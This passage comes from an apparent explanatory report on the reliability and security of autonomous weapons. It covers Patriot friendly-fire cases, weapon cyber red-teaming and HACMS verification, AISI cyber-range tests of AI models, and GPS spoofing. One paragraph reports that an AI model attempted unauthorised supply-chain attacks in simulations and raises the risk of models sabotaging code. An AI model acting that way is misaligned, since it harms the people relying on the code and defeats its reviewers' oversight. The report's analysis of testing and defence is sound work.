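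The Patriot case shows that a count of clean trials can be misleading. Testers could have run the system 30,000 times for four hours each and found nothing, although the fault was certain to appear after 20 hours of continuous running. Butler and Finelli point out that if the probability of failure changes during a mission, testers have to measure it separately at each stage, which takes even more testing. A single endurance test would have been more useful than thousands of short ones, and the Army ran one after the war.

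This case offers evidence both for and against fast updates. Soldiers in the field exposed the fault, programmers corrected it within days, and people died because the correction was delivered too slowly, but an earlier hurried modification had created the fault. GAO also found that American commanders had refused to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The Israelis found the drift by using them.

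The software error explains why the battery didn't fire, but working software might not have saved the soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) attributed the loss of one of them, a Tornado shot down on 22 March, to several factors. The Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than those that Iraq was likely to have. This was a failure of validation, because the software did what its specification required and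 a check against that specification would have found no fault.

The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's coded "friend or foe" signal. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's equipment had a fault, most likely caused by a power failure. A second, unencrypted code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to trust the system. They couldn't see the wider air picture because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports a simpler account from US Central Command, in which the Tornado's transponder failed, the Patriot misidentified the aircraft, and the crew acted within the rules.

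The cause of the other shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18, is harder to establish. A military investigation attributed it to the operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a Washington Post story of December 2004 in the AI Incident Database. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s and led a later study of what had gone wrong, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado was lost, he writes, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired at once. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley's account is detailed and plausible, but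 it is one expert's reconstruction. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of these incidents.

The panel judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and Patriots shot down two of these aircraft. That is about one shootdown in 20,000 sorties, so the Patriot would have met a target of one in 10,000. The rate was lower still when measured against the occasions on which a battery could have seen a friendly aircraft, which the panel puts in the millions. Yet two of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. When real targets are so rare, even a very low error rate makes a large share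 of attacks wrongful. Reviewers should therefore check what a failure rate is measured against before they rely on it to approve a weapon.

Testing had already revealed some of these problems. The friend-or-foe system had performed badly in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had made sure it was properly fixed. Hawley had warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode, and operational tests before the war had produced similar incidents. Such incidents were still happening in tests of upgrades when he wrote in 2017, especially when events didn't follow the script.

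Ding thinks such warnings fail because they come too late. By the time soldiers try a system, the developers have settled its basic design and changing it is expensive. He cites a study of military aviation accidents, which found that 70% to 90% of the decisions that mattered for safety came at the concept stage. Hawley told him that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and that the Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

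*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes certifying weapons before the government awards the contract. This would expose bad design choices before the buyer has committed. But the software will change a great deal before the weapon reaches the battlefield, so such an early certificate is better evidence about the design than about the failure rate. Ding prefers to involve soldiers throughout development, in short cycles. Early feedback is one part of the case for speed, and this approach would provide it without requiring the Army to get it in combat.

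### The gun at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007, at the Lohatlha training centre in South Africa, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung to the left while firing and hit the crews of the guns beside it, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. The defence minister told parliament that the gun was in manual mode, not under computer control, and that technicians had just repaired a stoppage (Lekota 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). Even so, people sometimes cite the accident as an example of a robotic weapon killing its own side.

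A board of inquiry found that the connection between the lever that selects the hand drive and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) says the police agreed that the cause was mechanical.

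The software theory dates from before the board reported. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he had seen this type of gun go out of control several times in earlier trials, and said he would want to examine its software. After the findings, he suggested that the crew had not fitted the stops that keep the gun from turning too far. That is conjecture, though a working stop would presumably have helped regardless of what broke. The public had only the minister's summary, and Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* records an opposition demand for the completed report.

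The accident is therefore poor evidence about autonomous weapons, but it is quite good evidence about trials. Two days earlier, another battery had done the same exercise, and each of its eight guns had fired at least 500 rounds successfully. Carelessly applying the 3/n rule to those 4,000 or more rounds would put the failure rate below one in 1,300 per round. But the rule assumes that failures are independent from round to round, and with a worn pin they aren't. The army learned more by opening the guns and looking at the pins than from all that firing.

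### Failures since 2024

An autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off California in July 2025. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat rammed the stalled boat, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, as videos obtained by Reuters show. Weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the towing boat's captain into the sea. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

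The accidents themselves are well established, but their causes are less so. One anonymous source with direct knowledge blamed both on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and third-party autonomy software. The Navy and the two boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon's innovation unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

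Tests are meant to find such faults, and nobody died. If the anonymous source is right, the accidents also show why testing each supplier's product separately isn't enough, because a fault may appear only when the boat and the software have to work together.

Friendly fire has also continued. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to a Navy investigation described in Defense Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incidents to several factors and describes the added strain on the crew from a Houthi missile and drone attack. Because a human crew was in charge, the case is little evidence of how often autonomous weapons fail, but it is relevant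 to comparing them with people.

Investigators cannot calculate a failure rate from the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 either. They would need to know how many similar drones had flown and what the others had hit.

### Weapons that keep learning

The drone's recognition network has so far been fixed, meaning that engineers train it, test it and leave it unchanged until the next update. Engineers can also build systems that keep learning from what they encounter in service. Ayeza Areej, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that approval means less and less for such a weapon, because it is based on how the weapon behaved under particular conditions at one moment. An enemy could also feed the weapon misleading data. Her examples from the wars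 in Iran and Ukraine involve weapons with growing autonomy, but she makes clear that none of them involves learning on the battlefield.

Each time the drone adjusts its network, it is running a new version, with no trial sorties to count in the 3/n rule. If 500 drones each learn from their own flights, the army soon has 500 different versions, and 30,000 clean sorties with the original are only indirect evidence about any of them.

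Areej wants continuous monitoring, limits on where adaptive weapons may operate, and reliable ways to step in or switch them off. Monitoring works much better if the whole fleet runs the same software version. Suppose learning raises the rate of mistakes from one sortie in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A fleet of 500 identical drones, each flying once a day, would make its first mistake after about two days. A single drone that had learned separately and reached the same error rate would take nearly three years on average, and by then its software would have changed many more times.

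Engineers can also restrict what the drone may learn. It could adapt its flying to the wind, for example, while the recognition network and the run-time monitor stay fixed. Or the drones could only record their experience, and engineers at base could use it to retrain one network, test it and send it to the whole fleet. Like any software update, this would restart the count of clean sorties, and the drones would have to keep using the old network in combat until the new one was ready.

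## Can intruders be kept out of the weapon's computers?

Nobody can promise to keep every intruder out of the searching drone, because it has to exchange data with its crew, maintainers and suppliers, and each exchange is a possible way in. But engineers can make entry harder and stop an intruder who gets into one part from reaching the rest. Audits suggest that the computers in many American weapons were easy to break into a decade ago. In a research programme from the same period, engineers built a small aircraft that skilled attackers failed to break into by radio.

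### How testers look for a way in

Testers start by mapping the attack surface, every point where data can enter or leave the system. For the drone this includes the radio, the satellite receiver, the maintenance port, the memory cards that carry maps, the ground station, the update server and the companies that supply parts with software already installed. A weapon with no direct Internet connection still takes in data through radio and radar receivers, and files can reach isolated computers on USB sticks and discs. Some weapons also share a network with logistics or personnel systems that have weaker protection. Owners tend to underestimate the number of these points. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), several officials say their weapons are more secure than other systems and typically have no direct connection to the Internet.

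The next step is a cooperative search for weaknesses. The drone's engineers give the testers design documents, source code and working passwords, and the testers look for as many faults as they can, such as an outdated component or an unencrypted connection between two computers. Both sides share what they know because the aim is to produce a list of repairs.

In the adversarial test, a red team playing the enemy tries to spoil a particular mission, for example by making the drone attack outside its search area or by stopping a cancel order from getting through. Ordinary soldiers operate the drone, and testers record whether the soldiers and their equipment kept the red team out, noticed it, responded to it and got the drone working again. Tying the test to a mission helps reviewers decide what to fix first, since an intruder who can read the maintenance log is much less dangerous than one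 who can reach the bomb release.

Whether a red team gets in depends heavily on the access it starts with. The Pentagon distinguishes remote attackers from "near-siders", who can get physically close to the weapon but have no permission to use it, and from insiders, who have a password. One weapon GAO examined kept out remote attackers but not near-siders or insiders. A drone that spends most of its time in a hangar where contractors come and go needs protection from all three.

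If a weapon passes a security test, one team failed to break in with the time and access it had. Defence officials told GAO that most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. A determined enemy could spend months or years. One weapon relied on its contractor's company network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. None of the tests GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts.

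Even a good team will probably miss a flaw. Suppose the drone's software has 20 flaws, any one of which would let an intruder in, and the team has an 80% chance of finding each. It will find 16 on average, but its chance of finding all 20 is 0.8^20, or about 1%.

Reviewers can roughly estimate how many flaws remain by hiring two teams to search separately. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with four found by both. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws, so its 10 are probably about a third of the total, which would be 30. Together the teams found 18, so about 12 remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. For software, the estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws, but reviewers still learn more from it than from a simple pass.

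### What auditors found in American weapons

GAO found that nearly all the major weapons that underwent operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that an enemy could have used to ruin a mission. In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A test official told GAO, reasonably, that such times mean little because an enemy with months to spare won't care whether guessing a password takes hours or days. The tests also show that the attackers needed little skill. Several weapons contained commercial software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up on the Internet.

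Programmes did not always fix the flaws that testers reported. One programme had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the remaining ones to take control again. Officials said they had a solution but that a contractor had failed to put it in place. In another case, testers got in using ten weaknesses that earlier teams had reported.

The crews were also bad at noticing intruders. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed despite being deliberately "noisy". One intrusion alarm worked correctly, but it showed red all the time, so the operators had learned to ignore it. When another team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed anyway. One team could watch the operators' screens live while it manipulated the system. These findings are a problem for people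 who rely on a human operator to stop the weapon.

The findings are old and limited. The weapons were still in development, so engineers could have fixed the flaws before soldiers used them. GAO did not identify the weapons, and the tests mostly reflect practice before the Pentagon began applying its cybersecurity rules to weapons in earnest, around 2014. Some programme officials complained that the testers had more information than an enemy would have. The testers and the National Security Agency replied that the extra information made up for the time and money a serious enemy could spend. The testers have the better argument, especially about drones, because an enemy can learn a lot from one that has crashed.

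However, GAO warned that the department probably had a generation of weapons whose designers had given security too little thought. Adding security later is harder and more expensive, and an old system can expose a newer one that connects to it.

Evidence from the past two years is thinner. In May 2025, a Pentagon official said that the department publishes analyses of weapons' weaknesses but that he did not think military commands really understood what these meant for their missions, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that testers had too little data to judge whether the systems US Cyber Command uses for its own operations would keep working under cyber-attack. The office repeated advice from its two previous reports. A lack of data doesn't show that the systems are weak, but Cyber Command should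 find this kind of testing easier than most of the armed forces do.

The US Army had a similar problem with its new battlefield command network, meant to connect soldiers, sensors and commanders. In an internal memo of September 2025, reported by Reuters the following month, the Army's chief technology office rated an early version as a very high security risk. The office warned that the Army could not control who saw which data, see what users were doing or confirm that the software was secure. The Army's chief information officer replied that the memo was part of the process of finding and fixing weaknesses, and it does suggest that the Army's reviewers were doing their job. But a drone's ground station connected to such a network could be exposed to its weaknesses, so it matters whether the Army fixed them before adding weapons.

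Outsiders now find it harder to follow such cases. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that a GAO audit of the test office found staff cuts had let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", some in survivability. The office also lost oversight of 90 programmes, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). On 30 July 2026 it moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a restricted network. The Pentagon said enemies could use AI to combine scattered details into a profile of a weapon's vulnerabilities. The worry is plausible, but the old reports had been public for years and a serious enemy probably has copies. The change will do more to protect future reports, but it will also stop independent experts from checking whether known flaws recur.

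### The drone that a red team could not hijack

The best evidence that engineers can keep intruders out comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2012 to 2017. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the project began by giving a red team the documentation, the source code and six weeks to attack an ordinary quadcopter. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves.

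The researchers first tackled mistakes in how programs handle memory, which many intruders exploit. If a program reserves space for 100 characters but doesn't check the length of a message, a longer message spills into the neighbouring memory and may overwrite data that determines what the program does next. The researchers designed a programming language that rules out such mistakes and rewrote much of the flight and communications software in it. By the end of the first phase, the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code.

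They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that arrived. A similar proof for the searching drone would rule out a bug that loses an order to cancel an attack. But the proof would set no deadline, so the drone might not act on the order until after it had dropped its bomb. It also wouldn't cover messages that never arrive because of jamming.

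After 16 months of this work, the red team tried for another six weeks, with full access to the source code, but could not break in by radio.

In the second phase, the researchers accepted that most aircraft will carry some software that nobody has verified. They used seL4, an operating system's core, or kernel, which controls which programs can use which memory and devices. A computer-checked proof shows that seL4's code meets its specification. The kernel can keep programs in separate compartments that communicate only in ways the designers allow. On the quadcopter's mission computer, the researchers put the security-critical software in one compartment and an ordinary Linux system with a camera application in the other. Boeing did much the same on its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots.

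The red team then received administrator access to the Linux compartment. After six weeks, it had not broken out of the compartment or disrupted either aircraft's flight. In one test, the team attacked from inside the quadcopter's computer during flight. The attack destroyed the camera application but did not affect the flight functions. On the helicopter, a safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

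A few six-week attacks on two aircraft would be modest evidence by themselves, but the proofs also cover attacks that the red team didn't think of, and the team started with source code and a foothold that a real intruder would have to obtain first.

But the camera application was not needed for flying, whereas the searching drone's image-analysis software chooses the target. An intruder who controlled that software could label a bus as a tank. The kernel would pass the label to the decision logic, because the designers intended labels to go there. Isolation can protect the list of protected sites, the boundaries of the search area and the cancel order, but it can't ensure that the labels are correct.

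In the third phase, the researchers added a verified run-time monitor that kept the helicopter inside a set area. In the final demonstration, malware could not make the helicopter leave that area, whether it was loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker or came preinstalled on a camera. With a similar monitor on the searching drone's bomb release, an intruder in the recognition software could attack only targets inside the search area.

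### What the proofs leave out

HACMS assumed that attackers had no physical access and that the hardware worked correctly. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can use them against many vehicles at once. The programme dealt with faults in code, so stolen passwords, badly configured systems, untrustworthy users and false satellite signals could still cause trouble.

A verified compiler called CompCert shows how much such assumptions matter. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. Researchers tested several compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. The bugs in CompCert were in a part that the proof had not covered and in the proof's model of the hardware. In the verified middle part, the researchers found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler. The proof worked very well where it applied, but engineers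 still had to check everything it assumed.

The other difficulty is the labor required. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and proving it correct took 11 person-years and 480,000 lines of proof. At that rate, proving the F-35's 20 million lines correct would take 22,000 person-years. Fisher and colleagues advise engineers to verify only the parts that security depends on, and to write the code and the proof together, because writing a proof for existing code is harder.

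Armies can improve the security of older weapons by moving their existing software into compartments on a verified kernel. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, compares this to strengthening an old building against earthquakes, and notes that a US defence law required the Pentagon to study the HACMS tools. According to DARPA, parts of the government and of the defence and commercial industries have since adopted them. But studying the tools does not oblige the Pentagon to use them, and the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons does not require a verified kernel.

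### Keeping false software out

An intruder who can't get in by radio may try to get the army to install malicious software. The usual defence is to sign software updates. Before releasing an update, its developers compute a short fingerprint of the whole file and sign it with a secret key. The drone stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. If anyone alters the file afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches and the drone rejects the update. The drone should also reject genuine updates older than the version it is running, because an intruder might use one to bring back a flaw that engineers have fixed.

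Secure start-up repeats the check each time somebody switches the drone on. A small program in permanent memory checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on until everything is running. This catches software that somebody has replaced in storage. It doesn't stop an intruder from exploiting a flaw in genuine software once the drone is running.

Signatures are useless if the intruder has the signing key. Developers can keep the key in a separate device that signs files but never reveals it, and can require two people to approve each signature. The drone also carries secrets, such as the keys to its radio link, and it may crash in enemy territory. Anti-tamper hardware can erase these secrets when somebody opens the case. This protection matters because the HACMS results were based on the assumption that attackers couldn't touch the aircraft. It mostly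 just delays the enemy, since someone with several crashed drones can ruin a few while learning how to open one without triggering the erasure. If all the drones share a key, extracting it from one could expose the whole fleet.

None of this catches malicious code added before the developers sign the file. An intruder might work for the company that writes the camera's software, or break into the build pipeline, the automated system that assembles and tests a release. The signature would then be genuine, so the drone would install the update.

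A component list, or software bill of materials, records every piece of software in a product, including those contained in other pieces. If somebody finds a flaw in a widely used component, the army can look up which drones contain it. Without a list, engineers may have to ask every supplier, and some suppliers won't know. The list doesn't show whether a component is safe, and an enemy who steals the list learns where to look for known flaws.

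A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires these lists for both custom and commercial software, ExecutiveGov reports. Officials must also assess outside components for untrustworthy sources and foreign influence, and protect build pipelines as critical infrastructure. Protecting the pipelines may be the most useful requirement for weapons, because an intruder there could get past every signature check on the drone.

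### Rules for code that AI writes

The same instruction encourages developers to use AI. But they must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and give it the same kinds of review and security testing as code that people write, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that safety or security depends on. The developers remain accountable for the result and must record which models and versions they used.

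Developers may not put non-public code into AI services that the department has not approved. Approved services must guarantee that they won't use government data to train outside models. MeriTalk reports that the review rules also cover AI-written tests. This is sensible, because a model may write code that handles a cancel order incorrectly and then write a test with the same error, which the code would pass.

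If somebody later discovers that a certain model tends to make a certain mistake, engineers can use the record of models to find the code it wrote. Human approval is harder to rely on. Suppose a model produces 5,000 lines of safety-critical code a day and a careful reviewer can check 500. The project needs ten reviewers, and if it has two, they will be under pressure to approve code they have only skimmed. Reviewers are also subject to automation bias, as are people who watch drones.

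Reviewers should perhaps also consider that a model might insert something harmful on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. This doesn't show that the model has sabotaged any weapon, but it is a reason to look for deliberate sabotage as well as honest mistakes. A proof would help, because a proof checker applies the same rules to code from a careless programmer, a spy or a model.

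### What AI changes for attackers

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had hardened the network and had not planted any way in. The AI models had to gain administrative control of the part that held the company's research. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

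Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. At the median price, an attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 60 runs. Skilled labour used to be one of the main limits on how many systems an attacker could try, but it is now a much weaker limit.

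The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff were watching for intruders. A set-up error also gave the models access to internal systems they should have had to reach by themselves. But the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). A human expert working with a model might also do better than the model alone.

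Safeguards won't keep these abilities out of enemy hands for long. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber ability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities in 2027. A state might not need to wait, since it could train its own model or steal one.

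### Why a test network is not a weapon

Zero Energy was largely an office network of Windows computers, and models can learn about those from a huge amount of public material. A drone's flight computer runs specialised software on unusual hardware, and much of its documentation is secret. The models could also work on the network for 15 hours without a break, but the searching drone flies for about an hour and may be in radio range of the enemy for only part of that time. An administrator's password also wouldn't necessarily give an intruder control of the bomb release, particularly if a verified kernel separated the release from the administrator's account.

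These differences protect the drone better than they protect its ground station and update server, which may run on much the same kind of computers as Zero Energy. The enemy can also study a crashed drone for months before using what it learns against one in flight.

Some other tests more closely resemble an attack on a weapon. According to The Decoder, an earlier AISI simulation called Cooling Tower represents an industrial control system. Many weapons contain such systems, and a ship may use them to run its engines. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, though the simulation had no active defenders and the model started with access.

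Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category. If breaking into a well-designed weapon is as difficult as those top challenges, current models may still be unable to do it. The weapons in GAO's audit, with their default passwords, were probably much easier to break into.

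### What AI changes for defenders

The same tools could let armies test weapons far more often. The testers in GAO's report had only a few days or weeks with each system. If the searching drone got new software every eight weeks and engineers ran ten automated attacks on each version, at $168 per attack, the model would cost about $11,000 a year. The engineers would also need a model that would carry out the attacks and a good simulation of the drone and its ground station, which would cost far more. Even so, the Army could afford to test every update for known kinds of weakness and save its human red teams for harder problems.

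AI can already find flaws that defenders have missed. According to Fortune (2026), in OpenAI's own tests GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which the company was reporting to the software's maintainers. AISI has used leading models to check its own research platform for configuration mistakes. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes trials of such models in defending government systems. A defender's advantage over an outside attacker is access to the source code and the right to change it.

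AI may help even more with proofs. Formally verifying seL4 took 11 person-years, which is more effort than most projects can spare, but current models can write computer-checked proofs. Because the checker rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it, an army doesn't have to trust the model, though people still have to decide what to prove.

Defenders are at their greatest disadvantage when repairing weapons already in service. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours. Officials on one American weapons programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but that testing a fix fully could take months. Some weapons could receive fixes only when they returned to particular bases. There are good reasons for this caution, but publishing a fix for a commercial component also shows attackers where the flaw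 was. AI can help them exploit it before the weapon gets the fix.

More staff would shorten the delay, but design probably matters more. If engineers have confined a vulnerable component to its own compartment, the Army may be able to keep flying while it tests the fix, because an intruder who uses the flaw can't reach the bomb release. If all the drone's software runs together, the Army must either ground the fleet during the test or fly with a flaw that the enemy knows about.

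## Can sensors and learned software withstand deception?

An enemy can misdirect the searching drone without breaking into its computers. The drone uses radio signals to work out where it is and camera images to choose what to attack, and anyone nearby can transmit a signal or paint a truck. A verified kernel and signed updates don't prevent this, because the software is working as its programmers intended, but with false information. Engineers have fairly good defences against false navigation signals, though some are expensive, and much weaker defences against objects that fool a recognition network.

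### False satellite signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are faint, and most civilian ones are open and unencrypted. Ramsey Faragher, who heads Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation, says it is very easy to write software that broadcasts perfect-looking copies of them, according to ERR's Estonian summary of reporting by *The Telegraph*.

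In June 2012, researchers from the University of Texas used such copies to take control of an $80,000 drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, *Drone Hack*, 2012). They set up a transmitter on a hilltop 620 metres from the drone, which was hovering at about 18 metres. Their false signals at first matched the real ones to within a few metres, so the receiver began following them without any obvious sign of trouble. The team then changed the signals so that the drone appeared to be moving. The autopilot compensated by flying in the opposite direction, so the drone dropped when the signals implied that it was rising.

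The researchers could briefly influence the drone's movement in all three dimensions without entering its computers or taking over its radio link. A safety pilot stood by to stop it drifting out of control. Making the drone crash was easy compared with steering it precisely, which would have required them to know its true position to within metres at every moment and predict how the autopilot would react. The title of the team's journal paper, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014), lists capture and control as separate steps. An enemy who can capture a weapon's receiver can't necessarily choose what the weapon hits.

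The drone also carried inertial sensors, a magnetometer and an altimeter, but they didn't protect it. Its software combined all the measurements into one estimate and weighted the satellite data heavily. For height, it relied on the altimeter rather than the satellite position, but it still used the satellite measurement of vertical speed to predict the drone's next position, and that was enough for the deception to force the drone down.

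The Texas test followed a more famous but unconfirmed case. In December 2011, Iran captured an RQ-170, a CIA surveillance drone, with only minor damage. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's radio link, which made it fly home by GPS alone, and then supplied false coordinates so that it landed in Iran. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims highly questionable, because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. Some experts guessed that it might have switched to civilian signals when the military ones were jammed. The Texas test makes the last step of the Iranian account more plausible, but it is not evidence that the drone ever used civilian signals.

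Cases from 2026 are better documented. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Defense News, 2026) reports that a stray drone hit a Latvian oil depot on 7 May, and that a Romanian F-16 shot down another, believed to be Ukrainian, over Estonia on 19 May. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic warfare for diverting its drones from targets in Russia. Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in late May, up from three at the start of 2025. They can reach up to 450 kilometres. The Latvian depot was empty, but the strike led to a high-level resignation in the country (Höller, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, 2026).

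According to ERR, the Russians use noise to make a drone's receiver lose the real satellites. While it is searching for a new signal, they send it a stronger false one. The drone then calculates that it is much deeper inside Russia than it really is, so it turns west, towards NATO territory. Faragher adds that the transmitters send false dates, wrong by years or decades, which can make a drone's software crash.

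Russia denies steering the drones. Researchers from Poland and the United States have traced interference in the Baltic to two sites in Kaliningrad, both next to known Russian electronic-warfare units, so there is little doubt about the false signals. It is much less certain that anybody aimed a drone at the depot. A transmitter that covers hundreds of kilometres can't easily track each drone's true position and adjust its signals to match, as the Texas team had to do.

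Even so, these incidents resemble the scenario Senator Gallego warned about, in which an enemy turns a weapon against its owner's friends. Ukraine had sent its strike drones towards fixed targets such as refineries and ports. The searching drone could do more harm after a similar diversion, because it would look for vehicles to bomb in the wrong country.

Ukraine uses false signals too. Its Lima system is named after the capital of Peru, where affected receivers show their position. RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026) introduces a New York Times story in which a company spokesman's car got lost on the way to the system's antennas near Kyiv because its navigation had jumped to Lima. The system has apparently countered some of Russia's best missiles, but RNTF, which campaigns for alternatives to satellite navigation, cautions that governments at war sometimes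 give out false information about such things.

### How to detect a false position

Satellite operators can sign their signals, much as developers sign software updates, so that receivers can reject forgeries. In 2012, proposals to do this for civilian GPS had no funding and would have left up to five minutes between checks of each signal, long enough for a drone flying at 30 metres per second to travel nine kilometres. Europe's Galileo satellites began offering signed navigation data as an operational service in 2025. Signatures can't stop jamming or entirely prevent spoofing. An enemy can pick up genuine signals with an antenna and rebroadcast them with their signatures intact, and a receiver that follows them will calculate the antenna's position instead of its own.

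Special antennas offer some protection against both jamming and spoofing. Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while a ground transmitter's signals all come from one direction, so the antenna can suppress signals from that direction. Newer Ukrainian long-range drones have such antennas. Faragher says the antennas are expensive now but could eventually make the Russian transmitters useless if prices fall.

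The drone can also compare its satellite position with its inertial estimate. A sudden jump from Ukraine to Peru is easy to detect, but gradual changes are harder. Suppose the inertial estimate can drift by up to ten metres a minute, which is less than cheap sensors drift. If an enemy shifts the false position by only five metres a minute, the two estimates will stay close enough to look normal, and after an hour the drone will be 300 metres off course. If the software also keeps correcting the inertial estimate with satellite data, as many systems do, the error can grow without limit. The inertial estimate is a useful check only if the software keeps at least one copy of it that satellite signals can't alter.

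A position estimate made by comparing camera images of the ground with a stored map doesn't drift. To shift that estimate across a border, an enemy would have to change how kilometres of landscape look. ERR reports that Ukraine has drones that navigate by camera and terrain and hit targets almost 500 kilometres from their operators. The method needs up-to-date maps and works less well over open sea, in cloud or after heavy snow.

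Ground-based radio navigation is another option. RNTF says Russia's Chayka signals are still available in Ukraine and are much stronger than satellite signals, though some advanced Russian weapons apparently don't use them.

When two sources disagree, the drone needs a rule for what to do. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), a review of studies on small drones, recommends research on systems that reduce a drone's autonomy or change its mission when they detect possible spoofing. The cautious choice for the searching drone would be to stop attacking and navigate home by camera. That would prevent many unintended engagements, but it would also let an enemy cancel the mission with a fairly crude transmitter.

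### Patterns that fool a recognition network

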